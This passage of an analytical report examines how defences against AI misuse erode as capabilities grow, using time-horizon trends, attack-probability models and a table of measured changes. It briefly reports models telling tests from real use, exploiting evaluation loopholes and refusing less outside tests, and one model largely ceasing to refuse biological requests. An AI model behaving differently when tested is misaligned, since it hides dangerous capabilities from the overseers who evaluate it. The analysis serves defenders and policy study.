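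In May 2026, after a CNN investigation, Dutch authorities took offline Motherless, a pornography site where the Ohio man had several accounts. They did not need another country's help because the site was based in the Netherlands. EU members must meet common minimum standards on the sharing of sexual deepfakes by June 2027, which should leave fewer gaps between their laws. Foreign authorities would still be unable to take down a site based in a country that ignores their requests.

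Free-speech law limits what American lawmakers can ban. Minnesota prohibited nudification technology in 2026, and xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns such tools but argues that the law is far too broad and probably unconstitutional. In August, a federal appeals panel found that the US Constitution protects the private possession of AI-made child abuse images if they depict no real child, though not their production or distribution. The 48-hour rule also worries free-speech groups. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves an unlawful image online, so it has reason to delete when unsure, and people could use false complaints to get lawful material removed.

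The main argument against relying on law is that the most determined offenders expect to avoid punishment or do not care about it. A state can protect its own hackers, and a person planning a mass killing may not expect to survive. Enforcement has been weak even for deepfakes. The domestic abuse charity Refuge complained of "woefully low conviction rates" for sharing intimate images before the British creation offence took effect. The law may well deter people who would never search for an illegal tool, but those people do not appear in court records.

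Police data do not accurately show how much technology-enabled abuse takes place, according to *Grok, Nudification and Addressing Online Harms to Women and Girls*, a paper from the British security think tank RUSI. A new law may even raise the number of recorded offences, because more victims come forward. Repeated surveys that ask people whether they have been targeted would be more reliable.

England's creation offence took effect about three weeks after X restricted Grok, so any fall in new deepfakes after February 2026 might have happened without the law. Researchers could compare England and Wales with Scotland and Northern Ireland, where similar offences were still only proposed in August 2026. People in all four places could use the same version of Grok, so a faster fall in the number of victims in England and Wales would be some evidence that the law helped.

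## How fast do defences weaken as AI improves, and what makes them fail?

Defences weaken at very different speeds, and some have grown stronger. A new language model can make a text detector nearly useless on the day the model is released, while chips on payment cards have kept counterfeit fraud falling since 2008. Measures of general AI progress show how quickly the threat may change, but how much a defence weakens depends more on what the defence relies on and how quickly someone repairs it. For several of the main defences, nobody has measured any change over time.

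### The pace of AI progress

The length of task that AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR gives models and skilled people the same tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model has an expected 50% chance of completing. Models usually finish several times faster than people. The longest horizon among public models was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks.

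The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could still be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

The cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score is also falling about 13-fold a year, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

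The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, when defenders have had the least time to prepare. The decline is equivalent to 75-fold a year at first and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold a year for two sets of mathematics problems, and of 10-fold to 1,000-fold for others.

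Neither trend measures the ability to carry out an attack. The tasks described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained, clearly specified and scored automatically. Some involve cybersecurity, but an intruder in a real network has no clear instructions and faces people who may notice and respond. METR expects time horizons in different fields to vary by several orders of magnitude.

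Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models easily because a computer can check the answers. When METR had models design new AI evaluations in its November tests, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

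Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary work, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

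The trends are probably a better guide to hacking than to biology. Hacking has some features that favour AI, because an exploit either works or fails and an attacker can find out at once. Laboratory work gives slower, less clear feedback.

Benchmark prices also leave out everything an attacker needs besides a model. If an attack costs $10,000 and AI accounts for $1,000 of that, a 13-fold fall in AI prices only reduces the total to about $9,080. For a crime that consists mainly of writing messages, the price fall could apply to nearly the whole cost.

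### A year between updates

Suppose that a company updates a defence once a year, and that each update suits the best models of that day. A year contains about 3.3 doublings of 3.6 months. Just before each update, the defence therefore faces models with horizons about ten times as long as those it was designed for:

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

If the doubling time is wrong by 10%, the factor is between about 8 and 13. The factor would be 1.8 with an update every three months, 3.2 with one every six months, and about 100 with one every two years.

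A tenfold longer time horizon does not make a defence ten times weaker. Even in METR's own tasks, equal multiples of the horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Some defences hold until models reach a certain level of capability, then fail almost completely. On the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run that finished. Suppose a barrier takes an expert 100 hours to get past and METR's trend applies to it. Models with a 27-hour horizon would need another 1.9 doublings, or about seven months, before they could get past it half the time. A defender who saw no successful attacks during those months might wrongly conclude that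 the barrier was not weakening.

### Cheaper attempts and the risk of getting caught

Lower prices also let an attacker try more often. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 9.6% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If the price of an attempt then falls 13-fold, the same budget pays for 130 attempts, and the chance rises to 73%. The defender would have to stop about 99.92% of attempts to bring it back to 9.6%.

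In practice, repeated attempts are rarely independent. METR reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker's attempts are closer to independent if the attacker changes the method or the model each time.

The calculation also assumes that failure costs the attacker nothing. Let s be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the whole campaign, for example through an arrest. The chance of success within n attempts is then

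P = s(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − s)(1 − d).

The table uses s = 1%, which is the same defence as before.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 130 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 73% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 47% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If each failed attempt has a one-in-ten chance of ending an attacker's campaign, making thirteen times as many attempts raises the chance of success by less than half. As attempts become easier to make, a defender may therefore gain more by making failure riskier for the attacker than by slightly improving a filter.

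How much an attacker risks by failing varies widely between defences. The risk is high when a DNA supplier reports a suspicious order and low when a banned chatbot user can open another account. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home takes no risk until a later step involves a supplier, a bank or a monitored network.

### When both sides invest more

Defenders can also buy cheaper and better AI. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe use simple models of ground invasions and software attacks to study what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In both models, growth in investment favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. In the invasion model, a small army cannot guard a long border, so an invader with a few more troops can go through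 a gap. Once both armies are very large, the defender can cover the whole border.

A simplified version of the software case shows how the balance turns. Suppose that a program has five serious flaws, and that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender has not found and fixed. Its probability is

1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]⁵.

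If both sides find 1% of flaws, the attack succeeds 4.9% of the time. If both find 50%, it succeeds 76% of the time. If both find 99%, the success rate falls back to 4.9%, because the defender has fixed almost everything the attacker can find.

AI is increasing p for both sides. Well-known organisations disclosed about 1,300 high-severity and critical flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview (Emberson 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*). The rise fits the theory, but nobody knows how many flaws remain, so nobody can tell whether software has passed the point where further progress favours defenders. Programmers and the AI systems that now write much of their code also keep adding new flaws.

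The favourable end of the curve depends on users installing the fixes. If attackers find every flaw and an organisation has an 80% chance of repairing each one in time, an attack on the five-flaw program succeeds 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The same progress in AI could therefore help a large technology company that installs fixes quickly while putting a small hospital that installs them slowly at greater risk.

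The simplified model probably understates the value of a head start. In it, attackers and defenders search for flaws independently, but if they use similar AI models, they may find many of the same ones. Defenders who get an AI model several months earlier can fix the flaws that attackers are about to find. This is the best theoretical argument for programmes such as Project Glasswing.

The theory fits other kinds of misuse less well. A program has a limited number of flaws to fix at any one time, but detecting AI-made images isn't a matter of fixing a limited set of flaws. Better generators shrink the difference between real and AI-made images that a detector measures, and once that difference is gone, more spending on the detector can't bring it back. In biology, a model can spread knowledge within months, while vaccines and protective equipment require factories. A bank that buys more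 computing power may get better at stopping fraudulent payments, but this doesn't make fraud victims harder to persuade.

Even where defenders eventually win, the theory doesn't predict how long the dangerous middle period lasts or how much harm occurs during it. It also assumes that both sides can increase their effort together, but the NCSC doubts that defenders can do this yet.

### Conditions for failure

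A defence that relies on a visible flaw fails when the flaw disappears, and this has nearly happened to people's ability to recognise AI-made images. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults identify pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and other obvious errors have largely gone, according to an expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image*. Some images still contain subtler signs, since training people to look for the right ones nearly doubled their accuracy on AI-generated faces, according to Macdonald (2026) in *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science*. Such training will stop helping once generators no longer leave those signs.

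Other barriers depend on something scarce and weaken when AI supplies a substitute. In laboratory work, sound advice and hands-on skill are scarce. AI is becoming a substitute for the advice but, outside a few automated laboratories, not for the skill, so the barrier probably now depends on hands-on skill alone. Hacking takes place on a computer, so a model can supply both the knowledge and the labour.

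Gaps in coverage can defeat a defence that works perfectly wherever people use it. DNA screening had this problem long before current AI. Better models could increase the number of people able to use DNA from a supplier that doesn't screen orders, though they do not widen the gap in coverage.

Volume becomes a problem when work arrives faster than people can handle it. If a team can test and install 100 software fixes a month but 130 arrive each month, 360 are waiting after a year, and the team has to guess which are urgent. A rise like the one Emberson found could leave many teams with a growing backlog, even though each disclosed flaw is a success for the people who found it. AI may also help reduce the backlog, because it can sort and test fixes faster.

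AI-assisted attacks may be increasing, but the evidence is mixed. The public list *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) contains 27 reported AI-assisted attacks from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. AI did at least part of the attack on its own initiative or with limited supervision in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. The list includes only attacks that somebody noticed and published, and only 57 of its 289 entries since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

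Edelman reports in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* that polls of American adults in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. The polls ended before the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks in November, and they would miss most attacks on companies. They are still a useful check on the list, because published reports can increase without more people being harmed.

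Slow updates hurt most when an institution has to agree on each one. The American policy on DNA screening appeared about 15 months late, and AI time horizons on software tasks grow 18-fold in 15 months on METR's trend. Better software models do not automatically defeat DNA screening, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) similarly explains that the report began publishing updates between annual editions because important changes can occur within months or even weeks.

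Elapsed time alone is a poor guide to when a defence needs updating, because some text detectors worked on years of new models and then failed on a single release. Retesting after each major model release would catch such a failure within days and avoid needless updates in between.

Layers of defence that share a weakness can fail together. Cryptography is the most serious example, because encrypted messages, passkeys and software update signatures may look like separate protections but rely on related mathematics. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 affect a method used in all three, one discovery could undermine several layers. Layers with different weaknesses are safer. For example, when an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra largely stopped refusing biological requests, separate classifiers blocked them.

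### Defences that recovered or grew stronger

Several defences have improved while AI advanced quickly. Developers made their safeguards against biological misuse much harder to get past, and safeguards may also be getting more precise. Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, and Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If Anthropic is right, most of the requests the model no longer blocks were harmless. Fewer false alarms would also leave reviewers more time for real cases.

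DNA-screening software recovered after an update, and text detection improved because AI improved. In both cases, a few organisations controlled the product and could test it against the new threat and update it for every user. Nobody can update the judgement of millions of email readers in this way, or hospital equipment whose maker no longer supports it.

Fixing a defence depends on tests that show where it fails, and tests of AI models are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A model might also refuse more requests in a test than in ordinary use, so safeguards could improve less in ordinary use than in tests.

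### Measured changes compared

In the table, "stronger" and "weaker" describe changes from the defender's point of view. The evidence is strong where researchers repeated a similar measurement or tested many cases, and weak where the result depends on one or two systems or on conditions that changed between measurements.

| Defence | Measured change | Period | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
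| Developers' safeguards against biological misuse | Stronger: expert time to get past them rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours | Two systems released six months apart, 2024 and 2025 | Weak to moderate: two systems, one subject |
| Restricted access to hacking ability | Weaker: the lag of open-weight models fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 | Most of 2025 to July 2026 | Moderate: a different index gave 6–7 months in October 2026 |
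| DNA-screening software | Repaired: detection of AI-redesigned sequences rose to 97% | Before and after a 2025 update | Moderate: computer tests only |
| Share of DNA suppliers that screen | No one has measured change over time | | None |
| Need for laboratory skill | No one has measured change over time | One large trial, mid-2025 | None, though newer models give better advice |
| People's recognition of AI-made images | Weaker: 71% for early Midjourney models, 54% for recent models | Early Midjourney to models released since 2025 | Moderate: compares generators of different ages |
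| People's recognition of voices | Slightly weaker on fakes (72.9% to 71.2%), much weaker on real speech (72.7% to 64.1%) | 2021 to 2026 | Moderate to strong: a repeated test, with newer generators |
| Video detectors without updates | Weaker: AUROC fell from 0.76–0.94 to 0.44–0.70 | Older test material to recent generators | Strong for these detectors, weak for updated commercial ones |
| Text detection by general AI models | Stronger: accuracy rose from 55% to 94% | 2024 to 2026 | Moderate: a small sample, and some specialised detectors failed on new models |
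| Watermarks and provenance records | No one has measured change over time in how much misuse they catch | | None |
| Remote identity checks | No one has measured change over time with comparable tests | | None |
| Chips on payment cards | Stronger: British counterfeit losses fell from £36.9 million to £4.7 million | 2016 to 2025 | Strong for counterfeiting, but criminals moved to other fraud |
| Controls on payments that victims authorise | Possibly weaker: British losses rose by 19% | 2024 to 2025 | Weak: losses also depend on the number of attempts, and AI's share is unknown |
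| Network barriers without active defenders | Weaker: successful runs went from none to 12 of 12 on the same test network | Successive OpenAI models, 2026 | Moderate: the network had a configuration mistake |
| Staffed network monitoring | No one has measured change over time against AI attackers | | None |
| Cryptography | Weaker: one proposed signature method lost half its key strength | July 2026 | Strong for that method, unknown for those affected in December |
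| Laws against sexual deepfakes | No one has measured change over time in the number of victims | | None |
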